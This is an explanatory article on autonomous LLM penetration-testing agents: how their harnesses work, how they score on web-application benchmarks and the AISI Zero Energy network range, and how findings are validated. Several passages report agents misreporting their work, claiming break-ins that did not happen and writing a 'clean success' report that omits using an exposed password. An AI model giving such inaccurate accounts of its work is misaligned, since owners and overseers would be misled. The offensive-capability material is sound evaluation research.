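# Autonomous AI Penetration-Testing Agents: What They Can Do Against Web Applications and Monitored Hosts

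## What is an autonomous penetration-testing agent?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. An autonomous penetration-testing agent is a language model that carries out such a test by running security tools itself. The model chooses an action, the software around it runs that action, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Researchers test these agents mostly against two kinds of target: web applications, which anyone with a browser can reach, and the computers inside an organisation's network. The research is recent. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counted two papers from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

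### The test and its stages

Penetration testing is much older than language models. Al-Sinani and Mitchell's *The Rise and Rise of LLM-powered PenTesting Systems* traces it to the "tiger teams" that government and industry formed in the 1960s to probe their own systems. Testers use the same techniques as criminals, but with permission. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 manual from the US standards agency, describes testers launching real attacks on real systems, usually to find combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would.

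The management of the organisation that owns the system gives permission before testing starts. A document called the rules of engagement lists which systems the testers may attack, which they must leave alone (NIST's example is a payroll database too important to risk), what they may do, when they may do it, and whom to call if something goes wrong. If part of the system is on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. This paperwork matters because a test can damage a system or knock it offline, and even experienced testers cannot eliminate that risk.

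Accounts of the stages differ in how finely they cut them, but most cover the same ground:

- **Reconnaissance**: the tester collects information about which machines, pages and programs exist.
- **Finding a weakness**: the tester compares what is there with known flaws and looks for new ones.
- **Exploitation**: the tester uses a weakness to get something that should have been out of reach. In a network this often yields a *foothold*, the first access an attacker has inside.
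- **Gaining privileges**: the tester turns a limited account into one with more rights.
- **Lateral movement**: the tester goes from one compromised computer or account to others.
- **Reporting**: the tester describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends repairs.

Testers rarely go through these stages once, in order. New access shows them more of the system, so they return to reconnaissance, which is why NIST draws the process as a loop. Some tests also skip stages. In a test of a single web application, there may be nowhere to move laterally. An "insider" test starts behind the firewall, for example with an ordinary employee's access, so it doesn't show whether an agent could have got in from outside.

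Penetration testing takes skilled labour, and the time and cost involved are the main reasons to automate it. Al-Sinani and Mitchell cite earlier studies that put a single engagement at around 80 hours, and NIST suggested that testing once a year might be enough, given the cost and the risk.

### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a web page or log in to anything. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a bare model, which answers one prompt once, from an agent, which repeats a cycle of observing, reasoning and acting. The *harness* is everything apart from the model that makes this cycle possible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes it as the system that "processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls, and returns results". Some engineers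 say "scaffold" instead, and the two words have caused enough confusion that the AI platform Hugging Face published a note on them, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and a penetration-testing agent can use the same one with different tools:

1. The harness assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a description of each tool, the permissions in force, and the task.
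2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request to use a tool.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it and adds both the request and the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the whole, longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle stops when the model returns a message with no tool request in it, or when the harness hits a limit on time, requests or text.

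So the model never touches the target. It knows about the target only what the harness has put into its *context*, the text it receives on a given call. The context has a maximum size, measured in tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), and it fills quickly. If each pass adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth prompt is 100,000 tokens long, and the fifty prompts together total about 2.5 million. Providers can reuse much of the earlier computation, which cuts the cost but doesn't raise the maximum size. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Other harnesses keep notes outside the context and bring them back in when needed.

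Two harnesses can give the same model quite different information about the same target, so a test score measures the model and harness together. A weak result might occur because the model could not work out the next step, or because the harness cut off the page before the relevant part.

The harness also has to enforce the limits of the owner's permission. A model can request a page outside the rules of engagement even when those rules are in its context, so it is safer to have ordinary code check each request before it reaches the tool. OWASP, a software security non-profit, issued its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* in 2026. The first requirement is that a testing platform specify and validate the rules of engagement. A platform that meets the 72 requirements of the standard's lowest tier should stay in scope, stop immediately on command and leave an audit trail. However, OWASP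 has no certification body, and vendors may assess themselves.

### Scanners, advisers and agents

Organisations already used automated vulnerability scanners before agents existed. A scanner compares the programs it finds, and their responses, with a database of known flaws and reports the matches. This is fast and cheap, but NIST lists serious limits. Scanners often report flaws that do not exist, and they miss flaws that are not in the database. They also judge each weakness in isolation, so they report three flaws as minor even when an attacker could combine them to break in. A penetration tester exploits a flaw to confirm it, then looks at what it leads to. An agent is supposed to do the same, and may well use a scanner as one of its tools.

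A chatbot that advises a human tester also differs from an agent because the human carries out the actions. Research on language models as advisers took shape in August 2023 with *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), in which models proposed each step and a person carried it out and typed back the result. In the same month, in *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) replaced the person with a script that ran GPT-3.5's commands on a deliberately vulnerable machine and returned the output to the model.

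Removing the person who relays commands and results between the model and the target does not by itself make the model a better tester. *AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025) compared an agent built on GPT-4o with a person using the same model through the ordinary ChatGPT window, on three practice machines from Hack The Box. Both approaches completed between 15 and 25 per cent of the sub-tasks, with the agent slightly ahead. With a model that weak, automation saved labour but added very little skill. The agent's runs cost $96.20 in total, against $20 for a month's ChatGPT subscription. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison is still useful because both approaches used the same model.

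Autonomy is a matter of degree. OWASP's scale has four levels, from "Assisted" to "Autonomous", and even at the highest level, someone has to set the scope and take responsibility for the results.

### Web applications and hosts

An agent interacts with a web application from outside. It sends a request for a page, which may include form data and proof that it has logged in, and receives a status code, some technical headers and the page. It can't see the program that produced the page or the database behind it unless the owner hands over the source code. The agent has to infer how the application works from small differences between responses. An error message might point to a flaw, or it might be what every visitor sees after a typing mistake.

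The application also records little. A typical web server log has one line per request, with the time, the sender's network address, the page and the status code. It often leaves out what the visitor typed into a form. Some owners put a web application firewall in front of the application to inspect requests and block suspicious ones. But when an attacker opens another customer's page, the log entry can look identical to one from a legitimate visit.

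A *host* is a single computer on a network, such as a server or a workstation. An agent works on it through an account, running the programs that the account is allowed to run, usually from a *shell*, a command line on that computer. The agent can get far more information here than from a web application. It can list files, active programs, other accounts and neighbouring machines, and when a command fails, it generally returns an error that gives the reason.

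Hosts can also record far more about the agent. The operating system logs who signed in. Many organisations add endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each host that records activity such as which programs start other programs, which files change and what connections the machine opens. EDR compares this activity with rules and known attack patterns and raises alerts, which usually go to a central console. Depending on its settings, it can also block an action, shut down a program or isolate the host from the network. An organisation may instead set its monitoring to ignore the testers' addresses during a test, as NIST allows, but the test then measures only the system's weaknesses and not its defences.

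One attack can involve both kinds of target. Some flaws in a web application give the agent a shell on the server that runs the application, and from then on the agent is working on a host.

### One run against an invented shop

Fernhill Lamps is a fictional online shop. Its owner agrees to let the agent test a copy of the site, supplies two customer accounts, and excludes its payment processor's pages from the test. The agent may send at most 1,000 requests, a limit called its *request budget*.

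Before the first turn (one pass through the loop), the context holds about 5,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions, rules and details of the two accounts, but nothing about how the shop works. On turn 1, the model requests the front page. The harness checks that the address is in scope, fetches the page and adds it to the context. The page contains several thousand tokens of product names and links, plus a header that names the server software. Over the next nine turns, the context gains a login form, a basket, a search box and an order history. The harness shortens long pages, so the text past the cutoff never reaches the model.

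On turn 11, the model logs in as the first customer and places an order. The confirmation page's address contains an order number. On turn 12, the model writes a conjecture that the shop may check that a visitor has logged in but not that the order is theirs. The conjecture goes into the context along with the next tool request, which is to open the first customer's order from the second customer's account. The response contains the first customer's name and delivery address. On turn 13, the model requests the same page without logging in and gets the login form, which rules out the possibility that order pages are public.

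In turns 14 to 40, the search box returns an odd error and the model notes a possible database flaw. It tries two dozen variations, and each adds the same uninformative error to the context. On turn 41 the context is nearly full, and the harness condenses it. The summary keeps the order flaw and the words "possible database flaw in search" but leaves out the failed attempts to confirm it, so the final report lists both as findings.

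### What researchers count

The *solve rate* is the share of attempts in which the agent reaches a goal that the organisers set in advance. In a capture-the-flag task, a security puzzle, the goal is to retrieve a hidden string, so organisers can easily score the attempt without relying on the agent's own report. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, and gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database may hold no reservation. A penetration-testing agent can likewise report a break-in that didn't happen.

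Solve rates depend on how many attempts the agent gets. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.2, the same agent can score 20 per cent in a paper that allows one attempt and 67 per cent in a paper that allows five.

*Steps completed* gives credit for partial progress. Organisers divide the route to the goal into steps and count how many the agent finished, which suits long attacks on a *cyber range*, a simulated network built for exercises. Deng and colleagues split 13 practice machines into 182 sub-tasks. The 2023 version of GPT-4 broke into only 5 of the machines but finished 95 of the sub-tasks. On the two hardest machines, it finished 10 of 34 sub-tasks but broke into neither, so it would score zero on a pass-or-fail measure. He and colleagues found that most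 benchmarks still use pass-or-fail scoring. A drawback of step counts is that they assume a particular route. Deng and colleagues had three certified testers attack each machine independently, then adjusted the list of steps because some machines had more than one valid solution.

*Valid findings* are reported weaknesses that turn out to be real. They can be measured as a share of all reported findings or as a share of all the weaknesses actually present. The Fernhill run scores one out of two on the first measure. Calculating the second requires knowing every flaw in the shop. Organisers more or less know this for a target they built, but almost never for a live one. Many benchmarks do not test for false alarms. The one by Deng and colleagues, for example, included no flaw-free targets on which a model could raise one.

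*Detection* means that an action raised an alert, and *prevention* means that the action was stopped. If 10 of an agent's 40 actions on a host raise alerts and the EDR blocks 4, the detection rate is 25 per cent and the prevention rate is 10 per cent. Rates per action can make a defence look weaker than it is. If each action had only a 5 per cent chance of raising an alert, independently of the others, a run of 40 actions would have an 87 per cent chance of raising at least one. Whether that alert matters depends on whether there is an *active defender*, a person or system that responds during the attack.

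## How well do agents break into web applications?

Agents do very well against web applications built for testing. In July 2026, an ordinary coding agent running GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 104 tasks in a benchmark that security vendors often quote. Agents do far worse at finding real flaws in an application's own rules, such as who may read which record. In an October 2026 test of this, the best of six agents succeeded in 23 per cent of its attempts.

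### Why web applications suit agents

Web applications and language models both take in text and return text. Most of the work of connecting them is ordinary programming, as Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) point out in *Baselines Before Architecture*. A script sends requests, a loop tries variations on an input, and a few lines of string matching search the replies. Feedback is quick, and a wrong guess usually breaks nothing. Model fees are also low. In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, David and Gervais (2025) ran 2,613 commands against 104 targets for $21.38 in fees, less than a cent per command.

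Models have also been trained on many public articles about web flaws, which seems to help. Koyalwar's talk *Watching Agents Work*, given at the 2026 BSides Las Vegas security conference, described what agents did when told only to hack a website. They rarely worked through the textbook stages. In most successful runs, the model at some point guessed the exact weakness at a particular address, with reasoning such as "this is classic SSRF" (a flaw that lets an attacker send requests from the server). These guesses were usually right and took less work than a systematic search.

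If this explanation is correct, agents should do best when a single response shows that an attempt worked and when the flaw resembles published ones. They should struggle when the evidence is spread over many responses, appears only in a browser, or looks like normal behaviour. The results mostly fit these predictions, although newer models have much less trouble with the browser.

### Harness against model on the XBOW benchmark

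XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, published a benchmark of 104 small web applications. Each contains a hidden flag that an agent is supposed to reach only by exploiting a planted weakness.

Several teams have built specialised harnesses and tested them on the same 104 tasks. David and Gervais's system, MAPTA, has a coordinating agent that plans, other agents that run commands, and a validation agent that checks the results. With GPT-5, it solved 80 tasks (76.9 per cent). *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PentestGPT V2, a successor to the 2023 adviser. It has structured interfaces to 38 security tools and a memory outside the model's context, and it estimates the difficulty of each line of attack so it can drop the hopeless ones. It solved 85 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 91 per cent with Claude Opus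 4.5. Specialisation doesn't guarantee a high score, however. Jaswal and Baghel's *AWE* (2026) solved 51.9 per cent, with a weaker model and far fewer tokens than MAPTA.

These scores can't show how much the harness contributed, because the model changed too. Dhakal and colleagues therefore ran three general coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, with no security features added. All three used GPT-5, with the same tools, scoring rule and limit of $0.75 per task. The researchers planted a new random flag before each run, so a flag memorised in training would not count. Each agent ran the whole benchmark twice. The team then compared Codex with the published scores of MAPTA and PentestGPT V2, and reran Codex with newer models.

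| Harness | Model | Average of single passes | Solved in at least one of two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenCode | GPT-5 | 53.4% | 64.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% (one published score) | – |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 83% (best of three trials: 85%) | – |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% |

The model made the largest difference. Codex's score rose 25 percentage points when its model changed from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with the same harness design. The researchers also raised the spending limit for the newer models, but this explains little of the gain because GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 tasks for $0.75 or less each.

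With both running GPT-5, MAPTA outscored Codex by 9.6 points. That is a real advantage for MAPTA's harness, but poor evidence for teams of agents, because David and Gervais used only the coordinating agent on this benchmark, judging the tasks too simple to need the others. Part of the lead may also come from extra reasoning, since they ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Dhakal and colleagues ran it at medium.

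Dhakal and colleagues calculated that PentestGPT V2 led Codex by 5.2 points, but they compared PentestGPT V2's best of three trials, 85 per cent, with an average for Codex. PentestGPT V2 averaged 83 per cent, so a fairer estimate of its lead is about 3 points. Scores move by 2 or 3 points between trials, so it's hard to be confident that a lead of this size is real.

Deng and colleagues measured a much larger benefit from their design. With GPT-5.2, a bare shell and simple prompting solved 54 per cent of the tasks. Adding the tool interfaces raised this to 68 per cent, then the difficulty-based planner raised it to 77 and the memory to 85. But Codex reached 80 per cent with the same model and without any of those components. Most of the 31-point gain therefore seems to come from things that a good general harness does well enough.

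The harness still matters. Codex beat Pi by 17 points on the same model, partly because it explored for longer (a pass cost about $28, against $12 for Pi). It may also have benefited because OpenAI designed it around its own models. General competence at running commands and recovering from mistakes seems to count for more than security-specific design. Older specialised systems look particularly weak by this standard. Deng and colleagues tested five of them with GPT-5, and none scored above 49 per cent even in the best of three trials. Many of their features made up for problems that models no longer have, such as very short context windows.

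Dhakal and colleagues tested Codex with two different security prompts, and both lowered its score, from 70 tasks in each pass to between 58 and 68.

All of these comparisons are approximate, because Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT V2 and results vary a lot from run to run. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each of two passes, but only 59 were the same tasks. Across both passes it solved 81, one more than MAPTA's published score. MAPTA had only one attempt, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the increase from 70 to 81 shows how much a second attempt helps an agent on web tasks.

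### A ceiling at 19 tasks out of 30

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, tested more directly whether multi-agent designs help, because they built every version themselves. They used 30 XBOW tasks chosen to cover 14 classes of weakness, and first solved all 30 by hand so that they could see where an agent went wrong.

The simplest version was a single agent. The next added an evaluator, which scored each proposed action and could send it back. The last also had a planner, which explored the target and wrote a plan before the attack began. With GPT-5 and three runs per task, each version solved 19 tasks at least once. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also solved 19, in a single run with Opus 4.5. A single agent using the older GPT-4.1 solved 9.

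The extra agents did make the results more consistent. The single agent solved 12 tasks in all three runs. Adding an evaluator raised that to 14, and adding a planner as well raised it to 16. The average cost per task fell from $0.90 to $0.59, because the version with a planner went off track less and gave up sooner. In one run without a planner, the agent found a way past a filter and then spent its remaining steps searching the site's image files for the flag.

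Codex with GPT-5.5 solved all but five of the full 104 tasks over two passes, so it must have solved at least 25 of these 30. This undermines Bouchari and colleagues' conclusion that the shared ceiling of 19 was a sign of "fundamental limitations in how LLMs reason about security". That ceiling applied to an earlier generation of models, run in harnesses with a 50-step limit and no browser.

### Which weaknesses agents find

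The scores by class of weakness show where the improvement came from. These are the averages that Dhakal and colleagues report for Codex over two passes:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Tasks | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure object reference | A user can open another user's records | 15 | 70% | 100% |
| Command injection | The server runs an attacker's input as a command | 11 | 68% | 100% |
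| Cross-site scripting | The site runs an attacker's script in a visitor's browser | 23 | 72% | 96% |
| Template injection | The page-building software runs an attacker's input | 13 | 50% | 92% |
| SQL injection | The database runs an attacker's input as part of a query | 6 | 75% | 92% |
| Business logic | The application's own rules have a gap | 7 | 79% | 86% |
| Insecure deserialisation | The server trusts a data object that an attacker has altered | 6 | 50% | 83% |
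| Local file inclusion | The server opens a file of the attacker's choosing | 6 | 58% | 75% |

The averages for the smaller groups are less reliable because, in a group of six tasks, one extra success in one pass moves the average by 8 points. Some tasks also count towards more than one class.

Agents are most reliable when the response shows that an attack worked, for example by including another customer's record or the output of a command. Blind SQL injection is harder because the database's answer is never displayed, so the agent has to infer it from small changes in the page or in the response time, sometimes over hundreds of requests. MAPTA solved none of its three blind SQL injection tasks, and four of the nine tasks that PentestGPT V2 failed required slow, timing-based extraction. Bouchari and colleagues saw the agent's context fill up with these attempts until its reasoning deteriorated.

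An agent testing for cross-site scripting may need a browser to run the script and see what happens. Bouchari and colleagues blamed the lack of one for all their failures in this class. But Codex, which also had no special browser tool, solved 72 per cent of these tasks with GPT-5 and nearly all of them with GPT-5.5. A browser probably helps, but a good enough model can often manage without one.

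Researchers have tested agents much less on race conditions, where an attack works only if two requests arrive at almost the same moment. Bouchari and colleagues included one race condition, and every agent failed it. The team's own harnesses could run only one action at a time. Claude Code could run actions in parallel, but it never recognized that the attack required this.

Two harnesses can also have quite different strengths with the same model. With GPT-5, MAPTA solved more tasks overall than Codex, including 85 per cent of the template injection tasks, compared with 50 per cent for Codex. But Codex solved 72 per cent of the cross-site scripting tasks, compared with 57 per cent for MAPTA.

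### Finding the flaw and finishing the attack

Koyalwar's BSides study tested agents on 54 web applications from the Argus benchmark, after dropping six broken ones from an initial 60. The agents received no source code or hints. Four open models solved 52 targets between them, and a group of Anthropic's closed models, up to Opus 4.8, together solved 48. Koyalwar does not conclude from this that the open models are better, because changes to the harness alone moved the results by more than four targets. The best single open model, Kimi K3, solved 45 targets for $24.09.

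Koyalwar then read the logs of 54 failures. In 46 of them, the agent attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack. Only one was clearly a failure to find the flaw. One agent worked out the entire attack but failed because it encoded one character wrongly. Another read the correct server name in a file but sent requests to the wrong server 24 times in a row.

Bouchari and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. Of the 11 tasks that their best version never solved, it failed to identify the flaw in seven and failed to exploit it in four. Newer models probably explain some of the difference, since many of those Koyalwar tested were about a generation ahead. The mix of targets matters too. An agent that works by recognition will quickly spot a familiar-looking flaw, leaving only practical problems, but it has much less to recognise when the flaw is a gap in one application's rules.

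### Flaws in business logic

When the agent in the Fernhill Lamps example opened another customer's order, the shop returned an ordinary page. This was a flaw only because customers aren't allowed to read each other's orders, and the response didn't include that rule. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about automated tools in general. A missing permission check is an absence of code, so it causes no crash and sets off no alarm.

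The best test of this so far is AnonVul, which Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovery or Memorization?*. It consists of 132 real business-logic flaws in open-source software, all made public between January 2025 and March 2026. One was in Graylog, a program for managing system logs, which let ordinary users create access tokens for themselves. Graylog checked whether a user was allowed to create tokens, but not whose token was being requested, so a user who asked for an administrator's token received a working one. The response looked exactly like a legitimate one.

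The researchers removed product names, version numbers and other identifying details from each application, then checked that the flaw could still be exploited. Six agents tried to find each flaw twice, once with only the running application and once with the source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding 20 per cent of the flaws without the source code and 27 per cent with it. Together, the six agents found 63 of the 132 flaws.

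Yang and colleagues sorted all 1,353 failed attempts by cause. In the largest group, 35 per cent, the agent failed to work out who should not be able to do what, to which object, and when. In another 24 per cent, the agent could not complete a test. One agent was testing whether a user could delete another user's login key, but it first deleted the key from the owner's account, which left nothing to test. In a further 22 per cent, the agent went in the wrong direction altogether.

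The 23 per cent headline figure is a strict measure because an agent must find the specific flaw chosen for the benchmark. GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects in the code-hosting program Gitea but still failed because none was the chosen one. An owner would have found those reports useful, but one who wants to know whether customers can see each other's data needs the agent to find that particular flaw.

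Business-logic flaws looked easy on XBOW, where Codex solved 79 per cent of the tasks involving them even with GPT-5. But there were only seven such tasks, in small applications written around the flaw. A real application has many more users, objects and rules, and nearly all of them work as intended.

### False positives and how to confirm a finding

Scores based on flags ignore false alarms. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, checked agents' claims by hand. They ran three older harnesses with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 on 20 publicly known web flaws, and told the agents which flaw to exploit and what evidence to bring back, such as the contents of a particular file. In 360 runs the agents claimed 132 successes, but only 69 were valid. In the other 63, they had mistaken an odd response for a successful attack, guessed the answer, or obtained it in a way unrelated to the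 flaw.

Current models probably make fewer false claims, but they still make some. Yang and colleagues attributed 14 per cent of the failures they recorded to agents misjudging their own results. One agent, running MiniMax M2.5, received a status code that normally means success and counted the attempt as a break-in, although the page showed a message that access was unauthorised.

A correct flag does not show how the agent obtained it. In Koyalwar's study, six targets returned the flag without any attack, one of them after an ordinary purchase. In another run, the agent already had a working SQL injection when it found an exposed password and used that instead. Its final report described a clean success and did not mention the exposed password, so a customer reading it would not have known to change that password.

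In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for this on a larger scale, in security puzzles of all kinds. They used two language models to examine the records of 1,435 attempts and found evidence of a real exploit behind only 62 to 87 per cent of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. The rest were not all cheating, because in some puzzles, such as cryptography puzzles, an agent can legitimately work out the answer by reasoning.

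The usual remedy is to have something other than the original agent confirm each finding. MAPTA's validation agent receives a proposed attack, carries it out, and returns a pass or a fail with evidence, such as data that changed. XBOW (2026), a vendor describing its own product, likewise states that it keeps discovery and validation completely separate. This design makes sense because an agent that has spent 40 steps pursuing a theory is a poor judge of whether the theory is true.

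Besides repeating the attack, the validator needs to make a comparison that would expose a false alarm. AnonVul's scoring software checks for the forbidden effect itself, such as a token that belongs to someone else. Yang and colleagues confirmed that each attack stopped working on a repaired copy of the application. Testers seldom have a repaired copy, so the next best option is a control such as the logged-out request at Fernhill.

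David and Gervais acknowledge that they still can't rule out false positives in business logic, because a transaction that seems to bypass a control may be something the owner intended. Someone who knows the business rules has to decide. Strict validation can also reject a real weakness that happens not to work in the test environment.

### Small applications, planted flaws and training data

The XBOW scores, even if accurate, may be weak evidence of how well agents can break into real websites. The applications are small, every one contains a flaw, and the tasks have been public since at least 2024.

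Agents can find weaknesses in large applications. David and Gervais ran MAPTA on ten popular open-source applications of 51,000 to 1.3 million lines of code. It reported 19 weaknesses in six of them, each with a working attack, at an average cost of $3.67 per application. The researchers rated 14 of the weaknesses high or critical. But MAPTA had the source code, which an outside attacker often lacks. In AnonVul, having the source code raised the average success rate from 11 to 18 per cent.

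The guarantee that a flaw exists is a more serious problem. An agent that knows there is something to find can keep going until it finds it. In a real test, it has to decide when to stop, and a failure to find anything is hard to interpret. MAPTA found nothing in four of the ten applications, including Gitea, but AnonVul includes a real access flaw in Gitea that became public between January 2025 and March 2026. The two teams may have tested different versions, but a clean report doesn't mean that an application is safe. Some evaluators are moving away from planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on current commercial software and hardware with no flaws planted in advance.

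There is some evidence that agents aren't just repeating benchmark solutions from their training data. New random flags stop a model from reciting an old one, and David and Gervais found no published solutions when they searched in 2025. Koyalwar also suspects that most of the recent improvement is genuine. But a model may still have seen the applications, or discussions of them, in training. Targets that did not exist when the model was trained provide stronger evidence. Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT V2 in a 2025 season of Hack The Box, where players attack newly released machines before any solutions are public. It broke into 10 of the 13 machines. The agent can't have memorised the answers, though these were complete machines, with more to attack than a web application.

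AnonVul provides the most direct measurement of how much familiarity with the software helps. When Yang and colleagues restored the software's name and version for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21 to 41 per cent. For Copyparty, a file-sharing program, successes rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12.

Memorised answers don't account for all of this doubling. An agent that knows a program's name may also know how its pages fit together, which is legitimate knowledge that a human tester would use too. The 41 per cent figure is more relevant to a company that runs well-known software, while the 21 per cent is probably closer for an application that the company wrote itself and that isn't described in any model's training data.

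### Vendors' scores and the newest models

Companies that sell these agents often advertise XBOW scores of 92 to 96 per cent, according to 0sec's *the XBOW benchmark methodology and verification* (2026). 0sec, itself a vendor, found that 39 of the benchmark's 104 applications no longer start without repairs because they depend on outdated software. Its count is close to those of David and Gervais, who had to fix 43, and Dhakal and colleagues, who had to fix about 40. Each team has therefore tested a slightly different benchmark. Since each task is worth about one percentage point, and agents solve many tasks in some runs but not in others, a score of 94 rather than 92 is not a good reason to choose a product.

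XBOW itself has made larger claims. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (Ziegler, 2025) reported that switching to GPT-5 more than doubled the performance of the company's agent. The comparison is with XBOW's own earlier agent, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 would have performed in a good general harness. In June 2026, XBOW announced that GPT-5.5 missed 75 per cent fewer weaknesses than GPT-5 on its private benchmark, but that figure doesn't show how many it still missed. Independent tests with Codex on the public benchmark found a similar improvement, with the average number of failures falling 76 per cent, from 34 to 8.

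Independent evidence is much scarcer for the models of autumn 2026. Yang and colleagues selected ten AnonVul flaws that none of their six agents had found, raised the limits to an hour and $50 per attempt, and added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Sol succeeded in 4 of its 20 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 3, and seven of the ten flaws remained unfound. Five of the eight successes across all the models came within the original limits, so a second try may have helped as much as the extra time.

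GPT-6 Astra has no score, because OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 of its attempts. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models refused the work, even after Koyalwar had gone through a verification process for security researchers.

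## How far do agents get in a company network when nobody responds?

OpenAI's safeguards kept GPT-6 Astra out of the AnonVul test, but the UK government's AI Security Institute has run the model without them. The institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that the model and its successor each took over a simulated company network in every run they completed, with no human help. The institute had built the network to resist attack, but nobody was watching it for intruders. Earlier agents usually failed at much shorter attacks, often because they lost track of what they had already found.

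### What an agent has to keep track of

An agent that tests a web application mostly deals with one program at one address, but in a network it has to keep track of many hosts, as well as accounts, credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity) and routes (which machines can connect to which). These depend on one another. A password belongs to an account, the account has rights on certain hosts, and those hosts may accept connections only from certain other hosts.

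Suppose an agent has a foothold in the office network of Fernhill Lamps, the invented shop. The network has 30 hosts, and the agent has collected 12 passwords. That makes 360 pairs of password and host, nearly all useless. The agent can't safely try them all, because many organisations lock an account after a few wrong passwords. One password would open the backup server, but that server accepts connections only from the administrator's workstation. The agent, working from the web server, tries the password, gets no answer, and writes in its notes that the password doesn't work. Sixty turns later, it takes over the administrator's workstation. It could now open the backup server, but it never tries the password again because of that note.

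In a web test, the next response often exposes a mistake, but here the mistake caused damage an hour later, without an error message. What an agent learns about a network also goes out of date as people change their passwords, sessions time out and machines restart. The record of an attack this long usually won't fit in the model's context, so the harness has to condense it several times and can lose details. A detail lost this way in the Fernhill web test led to one false finding, but in a network it could be the only password that opens the next machine.

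Networks are easier to attack in one respect, because there are often several ways to get from one machine to another. If nobody responds to failed attempts, an agent can keep trying them for days.

### The Zero Energy range

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers modelled the likely threats and put the design through a security review. The institute's earlier ranges, such as The Last Ones, had a route planted for the models to find, but Zero Energy has none. So the result avoids the biggest problem with the XBOW web benchmark, where an agent knows that somebody has left a flaw for it.

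*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the range, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber agency, helped review its architecture. The network had three Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate side, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks. A forest is a self-contained installation of it, so an administrator in one forest has no automatic rights in another. The network also had single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection on its hosts.

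Each model started on its own Linux machine, which was connected to the network, but had no login for any of the Windows domains. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. To prove it had done so, the model had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of that domain's built-in administrator account. The testers gave the model only this objective, and it had no internet access.

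| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every time, although the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the most widely repeated figures, 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. The median run took almost three times as long.

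The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still do so about one time in 20. Any rate between 78 and 100 per cent is very high for an attack of this length, and the difference within that range matters little to the network's owner. The runs also don't show whether the two Astra models differ in success rate, though the newer one was much faster and cheaper.

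The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. If that total includes text that the model reread on each turn, an agent that added 2,000 tokens per turn and never condensed its context would reach it after about 270 turns, with a final prompt of 540,000 tokens. In the real runs, the agents probably took more turns than that and sometimes condensed their context.

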